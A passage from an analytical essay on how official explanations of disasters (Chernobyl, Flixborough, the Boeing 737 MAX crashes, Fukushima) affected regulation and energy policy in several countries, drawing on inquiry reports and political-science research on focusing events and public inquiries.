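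Under the redemption defence, experts admit the mistake and say they have corrected it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found after Fukushima that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began to revise how it treated floods. Downer doesn't dispute that such corrections help, but he objects that nobody can know how many other errors remain, and the next accident may have nothing to do with tsunamis. He also doubts that regulators always make the corrections they promise. In 2012 the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply the lessons of Fukushima, over its chairman's objection.

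An industry may claim both that a calculation was right and that its error is now fixed. These claims contradict each other, but the defence can still work because people who reject one may accept the other.

Downer is more convincing about the explanations than about their effect on policy. His main evidence that they protected the industry is that governments carried on building. Countries had 547 reactors proposed, planned or under construction before Fukushima and 558 about a year later. But governments may have carried on because they wanted the electricity, and Germany turned against nuclear power although its officials could hear the same explanations.

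### When the defence is true

The best reply to Downer is that some accidents are special cases and that repairs do lower risk. He grants much of this himself. If an amateur scientist finds that water boils at 98°C, the thermometer is probably faulty, and regulators would likewise be foolish to abandon a method of assessment the first time it fails.

Aviation supports the reply. Downer (2017) observes in *The Aviation Paradox* that airliners are about as reliable as regulators calculate. Confidence in these calculations comes from experience, because manufacturers build many nearly identical aircraft, change their designs slowly and study the crashes. Tests alone could not provide it, since regulators commonly require that a critical system fail no more than once in a billion hours, and a single unit would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate that. There are too few nuclear reactors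 of each design to check the calculations against experience in the same way.

The claim "we have fixed it" deserves more trust from an industry with a long record on a stable design. Nuclear power has some evidence for such a claim, since accidents per reactor became rarer after Chernobyl, but Downer asks how many accidents the public should have to accept while the experts learn.

One can check a claim that an accident was a special case by asking whether anyone identified the supposed peculiarity beforehand and whether owners of similar plants have modified them. If neither happened, "special case" is probably just a convenient description. Chernobyl is a good test because the same experts explained it twice.

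### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, tested whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators started. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and they withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to raise it. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, steam bubbles in the cooling water can speed up the nuclear reaction, which makes more steam. The pumps slowed, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

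Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August. The IAEA's safety advisory group found the explanation plausible and within a week wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1. The group traced the root cause to the "human element". It described a "remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" and said that features of the reactor had made their effects worse. It also warned that the report was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

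The group corrected its account in a second report, INSAG-7 (*The Chernobyl Accident*, IAEA, 1992), after two Soviet committees produced new evidence.

| Question | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|
| Was it forbidden to run the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat? | Yes | No, although it should have been |
| Did the operators break the rules by turning off the emergency cooling? | Yes | No; the chief engineer had approved it, though they left it off for too long |
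| Would an automatic shutdown that they had blocked have saved the reactor? | Yes | Probably not |
| Had there been warnings? | None, according to the Soviet experts | Yes, in 1975, 1982 and 1983 |

The most damaging discovery was a flaw in the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the reaction there briefly sped up. The emergency shutdown, which lowered the rods, therefore probably played a decisive part in destroying the reactor. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the flaw in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to correct it, but did not.

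The group still thought that the operators had acted badly by changing the test on the spot and leaving too few rods in the core. But the operators had no convenient display of how many rods' worth of control they had left. The computer that worked it out was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. The group now blamed a poor safety culture, meaning a lack of commitment to safety among managers and staff, across the whole Soviet nuclear industry. The plant's former deputy chief engineer, whom a Soviet court had sent to prison, argued in NEI Magazine that even the second report was wrong about the cooling water.

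The 1986 explanation is a clear example of the compliance defence, and it protected the people who had designed the reactor and ignored the warnings. A Soviet court convicted the plant's director and five other staff. But the explanation did not prevent changes to the design. Soviet engineers began modifying the other RBMKs soon after the accident. They added neutron absorbers to the cores, replaced the faulty rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and installed a faster emergency system. A Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg later pointed out that repairs on this scale did not fit an official account that blamed only the staff.

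Although the 1986 report stressed the role of operators, it described the lessons about training, outside audits and strict procedures as valuable for all types of reactor, including Western ones, because every plant has operators. It found no reason to give up nuclear power, which it still called "acceptable and beneficial".

The 1992 report focused more specifically on the RBMK reactor and Soviet regulators. In most Western reactors, steam in the cooling water slows the reaction, and a strong containment building surrounds the core. The corrected account therefore gave Western experts a better reason to treat Chernobyl as a special case than the faulty one had. They were right about the physics, but this showed only that their reactors were unlikely to explode as Chernobyl's did. Fukushima's Western-designed reactors later melted down in a different way.

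### Flixborough

On 1 June 1974, an explosion at Nypro's chemical plant in Flixborough, eastern England, killed 28 people. The plant made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot, pressurized cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six tanks in a row. In March, staff had found a crack in the fifth tank. They removed the tank and joined the fourth and sixth with a temporary pipe, which had a flexible joint at each end and rested on scaffolding. Nobody with the right training designed the pipe, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. When the pipe gave way, tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped within about a minute and the cloud of vapour exploded. Many more people would have died if the accident had happened on a weekday instead of a Saturday.

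The government appointed a court of inquiry under the barrister Roger Parker, which reported in 1975. The court considered the original plant well designed and attributed the disaster to a coincidence of unlikely errors in a single modification, which it thought very unlikely to happen again. This account was favourable to the industry because it implied that people had made mistakes in an unusual situation and that a few improvements in how companies handle modifications would be enough.

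The government regulated anyway. Without waiting for the court's verdict, the new Health and Safety Commission set up an expert committee on major hazards, which asked what other factories could cause a disaster on this scale. In its first report, in 1976, the committee proposed that companies tell the authorities when they store dangerous substances above a set quantity. Regulations made this a requirement in 1982. Rules in 1984 required operators of the most hazardous sites to submit a written safety case, draw up emergency plans and inform people living nearby.

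The court was probably right that an accident involving a badly supported pipe between two tanks with those faults was rare. The committee's finding is compatible with the court's because the committee asked a different question, about accidents of the same kind. For that question, the amount of flammable liquid and the number of people close to it mattered, and the pipe hardly did.

Flixborough was only one reason for the new rules. In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic substance, over nearby towns. The European Community adopted a directive on major hazards in 1982, and the British rules of 1984 put it into effect. Without Seveso, British companies might have faced weaker rules or waited longer for them. Still, the committee had started work on the problem before Seveso, and the court's reassuring account did not stop that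 work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. New software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

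Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings in November. In response, Boeing emphasised the airline's repairs to the aircraft and correctly pointed out that the previous flight's crew had stopped the same problem with an existing procedure. Boeing was making a compliance defence, suggesting that better maintenance or a more alert crew would have prevented the crash, and it continued to call the aircraft safe.

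Meanwhile, FAA staff estimated in an internal analysis dated 3 December 2018 that if nobody corrected the problem, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over 45 years, or one every three years. They put the deaths at about 2,900, assuming the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. The estimate did not become public until a congressional committee released it in December 2019.

The estimate is consistent with the story about the crew and the repairs. The Lion Air crash required a badly calibrated sensor and a crew who did not recognize the problem in time, and both were avoidable. But with thousands of aircraft flying for decades, some sensors would fail and some crews would react too slowly, so more crashes were close to inevitable. The FAA's staff evidently understood this, because the agency expected Boeing to change the software. In November it had also ordered airlines to give pilots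 instructions for dealing with the problem. It judged this enough for the time being and let the aircraft keep flying.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after MCAS again acted on a false reading. The pilots had switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, as the instructions required, but at high speed they could not adjust the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on. The instructions were not a sufficient safeguard even for a crew that began to follow them.

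The estimate was probably too low. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft would mean one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service in early 2019, so the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after the analysis would have been only about 1%. A higher risk is a better explanation for the crash that did happen than bad luck, though bad luck is possible.

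Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months. Two similar crashes in less than five months, at airlines on different continents, made it much harder to blame one crew or one maintenance shop. Some people still blamed the crews, including Representative Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, who said at a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

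Graves nevertheless co-sponsored the House bill to reform how the FAA certifies aircraft, and Congress passed a version of it in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and to include them in flight manuals. It also made the FAA approve the company employees who check designs on its behalf, and required a review of manufacturers' assumptions about how quickly pilots react. The law applies to the whole industry and reversed earlier policy, since a law signed three weeks before the Lion Air crash had encouraged the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers.

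Congress did not end that delegation, and it soon softened one part of the law. The act had set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Boeing lobbied for an exemption. Congress lifted the deadline that month in return for smaller safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

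## Why did the Fukushima accident lead to different policies in different countries?

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan allows a cleaner comparison than Grenfell and East Palestine, because several governments commissioned their own accounts of it within months. Germany then closed its reactors, Britain kept planning new ones, the United States added some safety rules, and Japan stopped all its reactors but later began restarting them.

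The accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators kept the cooling pumps going, since nuclear fuel gives off heat long after a reactor stops. About an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, whose defences could handle 5.7 metres, and all but one of the generators failed. The fuel in all three reactors overheated and melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres. Nobody died of radiation sickness, but the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people.

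### Japan

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said that nobody could have foreseen such a wave. TEPCO had a financial reason to want others to agree, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for all the damage from an accident unless an exceptionally severe natural disaster caused it. The government refused to apply this exemption.

In 2002 government seismologists also warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along that part of the coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Their managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further.

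Parliament appointed an independent commission, which rejected the company's claim in July 2012. According to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), the commission found that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed decisions" despite several chances to act. In his preface to the English summary of the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" that people could and should have prevented. But he also blamed national habits such as reflexive obedience, and thought that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

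Kurokawa therefore thought the disaster was avoidable, but inevitable as long as Japanese officials and managers kept those habits. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. Blaming culture also gives a government few ways to respond, because a parliament can't legislate against obedience.

Japan's parliament replaced the nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which started work in September 2012, is more independent and applies its stricter standards to existing reactors as well as new ones. But parliament passed the law creating it in June 2012, about two weeks before the commission reported. The commission's public hearings may have helped bring about the change, though the government had already promised a more independent regulator in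 2011.

By May 2012 every Japanese reactor was idle, mainly because local leaders would not agree to restarts after routine maintenance. The government planned to give up nuclear power by the 2030s, but that December it lost the election to the Liberal Democratic Party, which favoured restarting reactors. The first reactor to meet the new safety standards restarted in 2015. In February 2025 the cabinet approved an energy plan that dropped the aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible.

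In January 2026 TEPCO itself restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. This brought the number of restarted reactors to 15 (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026), of the 54 Japan had before the accident. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the reactor as helping Japan meet electricity demand during a global oil crisis, and reports that the spent fuel pools at three plants will be full within five years.

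The commission's verdict has stood since 2012 while Japan's policy on nuclear power has reversed, so the verdict can't have determined whether the country used reactors. The new standards have lasted better. They require a separate backup control facility in case of a terrorist attack. Haberler reports in *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) that delays in building one will keep another Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor shut for more than a year longer than planned. Ziegler reports in *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken* (2026) that late start-ups and a data scandal have slowed Japan's nuclear revival as a whole.

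The courts came closer to TEPCO's version. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because the tsunami was so much larger than the forecast one that defences based on the forecast would probably have failed. In 2025 it upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, accepting that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The acquittal doesn't strictly contradict the inquiry's findings, because a criminal court needs more proof than an inquiry, but a Japanese reader can now find official support for either account.

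### Germany

In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by 8 or 14 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, she suspended the extension, and the next day the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. Two weeks later her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

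Merkel's government consulted two bodies. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply had 17 members, including the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a cardinal, a trade union leader and the former head of the chemical company BASF, but no nuclear engineer.

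*Germany's energy transition* (Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, 2011) states that the risks of nuclear energy "have not changed since Fukushima", but that people's perception of them has. It gives three reasons. The accident happened in a high-tech country, so Germans could no longer believe that it couldn't happen to them. For weeks, nobody could end it or say how much damage it would do. And a wave that the reactors weren't designed to withstand caused it, which showed that safety calculations are only as reliable as their assumptions.

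The members disagreed about what followed. Some rejected nuclear power outright. They thought it wrong to dismiss accidents beyond a plant's design limits as "residual risk", because the damage from a meltdown has no clear boundary in space or time. They also argued that society can't accept learning from accidents as a way to make reactors safer, as it does with roads and buildings. Other members thought that every energy source has risks, which should be compared. They concluded that Germany could replace its reactors with less risky alternatives, mainly renewable energy and greater efficiency.

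Part of the disagreement was over whether to judge a risk by its expected damage, meaning the damage multiplied by its probability. If one technology kills one person every year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, the expected damage of both is one death a year. The commission held that it is not irrational to consider the second technology worse.

Both camps recommended closing the reactors as soon as Germany could replace them, within a decade. Only the first camp relied on the idea that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, a mild version of "inevitable by design". The second camp thought Germany's alternatives were reason enough, and the commission accepted that another country could reasonably decide in favour of nuclear power.

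Merkel took up the argument about residual risk in parliament on 9 June. She said that one could accept this risk only if convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, the accident would never happen, and that Fukushima had changed her mind. Parliament voted for the phase-out by 513 votes to 79. The change was smaller than it seemed, because an agreement between the government and the power companies had already limited the reactors' lives in 2000. The new law, with a final date of 2022, largely restored that policy, which Merkel had overturned months earlier.

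Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused a gas shortage. By then supporters of the exit were using other arguments. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2023) defended it by arguing that nuclear power was expensive and that droughts would leave too little river water for cooling. According to *The Energiewende at a Crossroad*, by the German nuclear industry association KernD, the current government's coalition agreement doesn't mention nuclear fission.

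### Britain

On the day Merkel suspended the extension, Britain's energy secretary, Chris Huhne, asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, what the British industry could learn from Fukushima. Weightman treated the question of whether to use nuclear power as outside his job.

Weightman (2011), in *Japanese earthquake and tsunami*, saw "no reason for curtailing the operation" of British nuclear plants. The earthquake and tsunami were far more severe than any Britain could expect. Nearly all British reactors used gas for cooling, which gives operators more time to respond when cooling fails. Britain also required owners to review the safety of every plant at least once a decade, whereas such reviews in Japan had been partly voluntary.

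In effect, Weightman argued that the accident was avoidable with better planning and regulation of the kind Britain already had. Downer calls this the relevance defence, but it was a good argument here because Britain's reactors and geology did differ from Japan's, and the IAEA had already recommended improvements to Japan's regulator in 2007. Weightman still asked the industry to recheck its flood defences and its dependence on outside power and supplies.

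Huhne, who had opposed nuclear power before entering government, said that nuclear power could "go on powering homes and businesses", according to the government's announcement, *Final Fukushima report published*. The Construction Index's *Carry on chaps! Nuclear programme gets the all-clear* (2011) treated the inspector's findings as clearance for eight new power stations. The programme dated from 2008, and the government had approved the eight sites in July 2011, after the inspector's interim findings, which reached the same conclusion, but before the final ones.

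Mostly because of the cost, companies have started building large reactors at only two of the eight sites, Hinkley Point and Sizewell. German policy also contributed. In 2012 the German companies RWE and E.ON abandoned their plans for two British plants, and RWE cited the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out.

### The United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a task force of its own senior staff to review the lessons of the accident. In *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) thought a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and saw no imminent danger in keeping the plants running. But they called the rules for events more severe than a plant was designed to withstand a "patchwork" that had been added piece by piece and was partly voluntary.

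The task force also considered Three Mile Island. After that accident, the NRC had made some changes that did little for safety and that it later removed, so Miller and colleagues focused only on weaknesses clearly connected to Fukushima. They made 12 recommendations, and the NRC sorted all but the most ambitious into three categories, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012) noted.

| What the task force wanted | What the NRC did |
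|---|---|
| One coherent set of rules for unlikely but severe events | Did not adopt it |
| Plants able to survive a long loss of power | Ordered it in March 2012 and made it a general rule in 2019 |
| Reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools | Ordered them in March 2012 and made them a general rule in 2019 |
| Stronger vents on reactors of Fukushima's type | Ordered them in March 2012 |
| Upgraded protection against earthquakes and floods | Made owners recalculate the hazards, but dropped a general rule that their emergency strategies must allow for the results |
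| Combined emergency procedures, with training and drills | Dropped most of the detailed requirements in 2019 |

Plants met the first order with portable pumps and generators that staff can connect after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had already required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, so the portable equipment extended an existing approach.

The commissioners voted three to two to cut back the staff's draft of the general rule. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that they split along party lines, with the Republicans in the majority. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) explains that the NRC can generally impose new requirements on existing plants only if they substantially increase safety, and the majority found no basis for saying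 that the requirements they cut would do so. They argued that the agency could still act plant by plant. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) estimates that the remaining requirements added only about $110,000 in costs per site, because the plants had already carried out the orders.

The task force's finding that such an accident was unlikely made the larger changes easier to refuse, because it is hard to prove that preparing for an unlikely event would make people substantially safer. TEPCO's managers had the same difficulty with the estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami.

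The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026 (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*). That month the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, following an executive order by President Trump. According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would define which events fall inside and outside the design basis so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The agency says it will base its thresholds on data. Before 2011, TEPCO would not have counted a 14-metre tsunami at Fukushima as credible, so the effect of these thresholds depends heavily on who decides which data count.

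### Opinion in different countries

In a WIN-Gallup International poll of 47 countries shortly after the accident, 49% supported nuclear power and 57% recalled supporting it before the accident. Fischhoff's experiments give reason to doubt such memories.

Stronger evidence comes from surveys that had started before the accident. *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel et al., 2015) used them to compare Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Concern about the environment rose significantly among Germans. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near reactors. German concern eased after the government announced the closures, which suggests that policy and opinion affected each other. Poortinga and colleagues (2013) found that British attitudes stayed fairly stable, while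 the Japanese lost trust in nuclear regulation.

These differences match the policies of 2011, but they don't show that official accounts caused those policies. In *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy*, Wittneben (2012) compared Germany with Britain and suggested five reasons why their policies diverged: the German state elections, media coverage, trust in renewable energy, a history of protest against nuclear power, and a sense of cultural closeness to Japan. Her list is an interpretation of two cases, not a statistical test, but only one of the five reasons, media coverage, has much to do with how anyone explained the accident.

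### How much the accounts mattered

| Country | How the main official account presented the accident | Policy | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Man-made and avoidable | New regulator and stricter standards; reactors stopped, then gradually restarted | Criticism of the old regulator |
| Germany | A kind of accident that nobody can rule out | Phase-out, completed in 2023 | Phase-out agreed in 2000 and weakened in 2010 |
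| Britain | Avoidable, and very unlikely in British conditions | New reactors still planned | Building programme from 2008 |
| United States | Unlikely at home, but a sign of gaps in the rules | Orders in 2012 and a narrow rule in 2019 | Preparations for fires and explosions after 2001 |

The order of events counts against the idea that a country's account of the accident affected its policy. The table alone supports that idea, because the only country whose commission thought such accidents could not be ruled out is also the only one that gave up nuclear power. But Merkel closed the oldest reactors before the Ethics Commission existed. Her government then asked the commission an ethical question about energy, while Huhne asked his inspector a technical question about safety. Each got an answer that suited the policy their government was already pursuing.

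Germany's technical experts reached findings similar to Weightman's in Britain, and neither country expects tsunamis like Japan's. Germany still decided to close its reactors, so reassuring technical findings were not enough to keep reactors open.

Believing that accidents are inevitable does not always lead people to oppose a technology. In *Fukushima-what have we learned so far?* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2011), Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association told his colleagues to accept that nuclear accidents happen. He compared them to air crashes, which people regard as almost inevitable and tolerate for the benefits of flying. He could still support new reactors because he thought even the worst accidents did limited harm. He and the Ethics Commission agreed that nobody could promise safety, but they disagreed about how bad an accident would be and what could replace the reactors.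 Perrow's case against nuclear power had also depended on these two questions.

The accident had a clearer effect on the technical rules. The American orders on power, vents and fuel pools all addressed problems that arose at Fukushima. But these lessons came from the physical facts, which every inquiry accepted, and engineers would probably have drawn them whether they thought the accident inevitable or avoidable.

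The Ethics Commission's main effect may have been to make Merkel's decision acceptable to people who had supported nuclear power until then. Its members stressed that people could agree with them without opposing nuclear power on principle, and most of the politicians who had voted for longer reactor lives in 2010 voted for the phase-out eight months later. Merkel would have had more trouble defending the change with only the engineers' findings to support it, though she would probably have made it anyway after her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg.

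## Does the account matter once politics and timing are counted?

After Fukushima, four governments mostly did what they were already inclined to do. Four decisions about one accident are a small sample, but political scientists who have compared many disasters also find that the explanation for a disaster is only one of several influences on policy.

### Ideas on the shelf

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularized the idea, thought a new policy becomes likely when a recognized problem, a worked-out solution and a favourable political mood come together. A disaster helps because it makes a failure hard to ignore. As Warnement puts it, a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 car accidents.

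Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that researchers could test it. His definition requires the event to be sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time, so nobody has extra time to prepare an explanation. The definition doesn't consider why the event happened, so both a fluke and a long-predicted failure can be focusing events.

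Birkland also studied when such events lead to new policy. Congress tightened aviation security quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he found that many of the ideas were already "on the shelf". Officials had debated them after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel tank vapour, not a bomb, caused the TWA 800 explosion, so a mistaken early account helped to prepare the later rules.

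The main remedies lawmakers took up after the Washington collision and, in Germany, after Fukushima were also years old. An account may therefore have its main effect after the next disaster, when politicians need a remedy quickly and somebody has one ready. Researchers who look only at the months after a report would miss this effect.

### What separates large changes from cosmetic ones

*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume of essays and case studies, compares regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), explains that the volume examines how crises change regulation, not whether they do. The chapter notes that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to little regulatory change, while the American acid rain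 programme of 1990 came without a crisis. Wiener (2014), one of the volume's editors, said in a conference talk that crises "sometimes" spur new regulation. He also suggested that people may find an accident more scandalous in a safer society.

At the same conference, Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, listed what separates "significant" from "cosmetic" change:

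- whether the government had already invested in reforms that had stalled
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims
- how close the crisis seemed to people's own lives and institutions
- how well a narrative of the crisis worked in politics
- whether several similar crises had occurred

Only the fourth factor is directly about accounts, but the second and third partly depend on them. For instance, Western officials who called Chernobyl a Soviet accident made it seem more distant. The list doesn't show how much each factor matters. Balleisen also said that reform often takes a decade or more. In 2014, he asked whether the changes after Deepwater Horizon were limited or cosmetic, but the most important technical rule didn't come out until 2016.

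### Contests over the frame

*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 'T Hart and McConnell, 2009) compares 15 crises and describes how politicians and their critics compete to interpret a crisis in ways that protect their careers and advance their policies. Some may play the event down as an unfortunate incident. Others accept that it is serious but defend existing policy, and a third group treats it as proof that the policy has failed.

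People who want to play down an accident and people who want reform can both describe accidents as inevitable or avoidable. Someone playing down an accident can call it bad luck or blame one careless worker, and Boeing's response to the Lion Air crash was closer to blaming a worker. Someone who wants reform can say that the accident was avoidable or that another is bound to happen, and the Deepwater Horizon commission said both in the same report.

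Boin and colleagues used the 15 cases to identify factors that may explain which leaders survive and which policies change, so testing those factors requires other cases.

### Do people believe an inquiry more than a politician?

A government might appoint an inquiry because people trust judges more than ministers. In *If They Get It Right*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006) tested whether an inquiry's account has more effect than the same words from a politician. In two online experiments in July 2004, 474 British adults read a newspaper-style story about Nerpo, an invented drug that the Department of Health had approved and later withdrawn. Nerpo was based on Opren, its name spelled backwards, an arthritis drug that its makers withdrew in 1982 after 83 deaths.

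In the main experiment, some people then read a favourable judgement, which said that nobody had evidence of the danger when the department approved the drug and that "some risk is always involved" in new medicines. Others read a critical judgement, which said that the approval was a mistake and that the department had waited nearly a year after an American warning, possibly causing damage "which could have been avoided". Half the participants read the judgement as the conclusions of a public inquiry under a senior judge. The others read it as a speech, by the health minister if it was favourable and by the leader of the opposition if it was critical.

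The critical judgement raised an index of responsibility from 6.97 to 7.69 on a ten-point scale. The index included whether officials should resign and whether the department needed reform. Whether a judge or a politician delivered the judgement made no detectable difference, but with only about 60 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

People's trust in the inquiry depended on its conclusions. They rated the critical inquiry 6.22 out of ten for credibility and the favourable one 4.13, barely above the politicians' speeches, which scored 3.85 and 3.77. Sulitzeanu-Kenan called this "conditional credibility" and cited the 2003 inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert. Commentators praised its chairman, Lord Hutton, until his report largely cleared the government, and then many ridiculed him.

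The experiment comes close to testing the effect of calling a disaster inevitable rather than avoidable, but one text also described the department's behavior more favorably than the other. Participants also thought the critical version of the Nerpo story was more accurate, so a story in which the department looked less guilty might have given a different result. Still, the experiment suggests that inquiry members who conclude that nobody could have known will have trouble convincing the public, however good their evidence.

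### After the report comes out

Most people learn an inquiry's findings from journalists, who write their own account of them. Ewart and McLean (2015), in *Ducking for cover in the 'blame game'*, studied how two newspapers, *The Courier-Mail* and *The Australian*, covered the inquiry into the 2010–11 floods in Queensland, Australia. The inquiry's final report blamed nobody, but the papers presented it as a story of failure in their news stories and kept asking who was to blame in their editorials and opinion pieces. Ewart and McLean argue that this left the papers less able to help people discuss how to prevent similar disasters. They did not study the coverage's effect on readers or policy.

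Officials also have to interpret a report before they can act on it. On 7 February 2009, known as Black Saturday, bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria killed 173 people and destroyed about 2,000 homes. A royal commission held 155 days of hearings and made 67 recommendations in July 2010. The state government accepted them and set up a monitor to report on progress. The monitor found that, by 2014, agencies had carried out most of the more than 300 resulting actions on time.

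The most important recommendation was to revise the "Stay or Go" policy, which left householders to choose between defending their homes and leaving early. The commission wanted emergency agencies to give specific warnings and tell people what to do. This moved much of the responsibility from householders to the agencies.

Dwyer, Hardy and Maguire (2020), in *Post-Inquiry Sensemaking*, interviewed 62 emergency managers and specialists about the change. They found that the commission's report had created new uncertainty, and that discussing it sometimes made the uncertainty worse. The commission wrote, for example, that "the heightened risk on the worst days demands a different response", but a fire officer still had to decide what to broadcast to a particular town. The uncertainty did not stop the agencies from completing 13 of the 15 actions under this recommendation by 2014. But it shows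 that a government that accepts an inquiry's account still has to work out what the account requires.

British governments have a weaker record. The Institute for Government (2025) found that inquiries had become larger, longer and more expensive, but public bodies too often failed to make changes afterwards.

### Why attention may not become policy

One reason may be that a disaster uses up the money and effort that prevention needs. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a working paper on climate disasters, presents a model in which a disaster has two opposite effects. Voters overestimate the chance of another one, which makes them value prevention more. But the disaster also destroys part of the country's output and creates a need to rebuild, so people have to give up more for each pound spent on prevention.

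A simplified example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a country has 100 units to spend, and a storm destroys 10 and requires another 10 for repairs. If the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to what people have left, it rises by 100/80 − 1, or 25%. Prevention will increase only if the storm raises the perceived value of prevention by more than that. A worse storm raises both values, so the most severe disasters don't necessarily lead to the most prevention.

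Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with eight storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other countries, although concern about global warming tended to rise more where the storms did more damage. Galanis and colleagues are right to call this an illustration, not a test, because neither group had passed any such laws before 1990. Without an earlier trend, we can't tell whether the two groups would otherwise have passed laws at the same rate.

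The resource effect is probably smaller for most technological accidents, which rarely destroy much of a country's output. But officials' time and attention are also limited, so an agency busy compensating victims has less of both for new rules.

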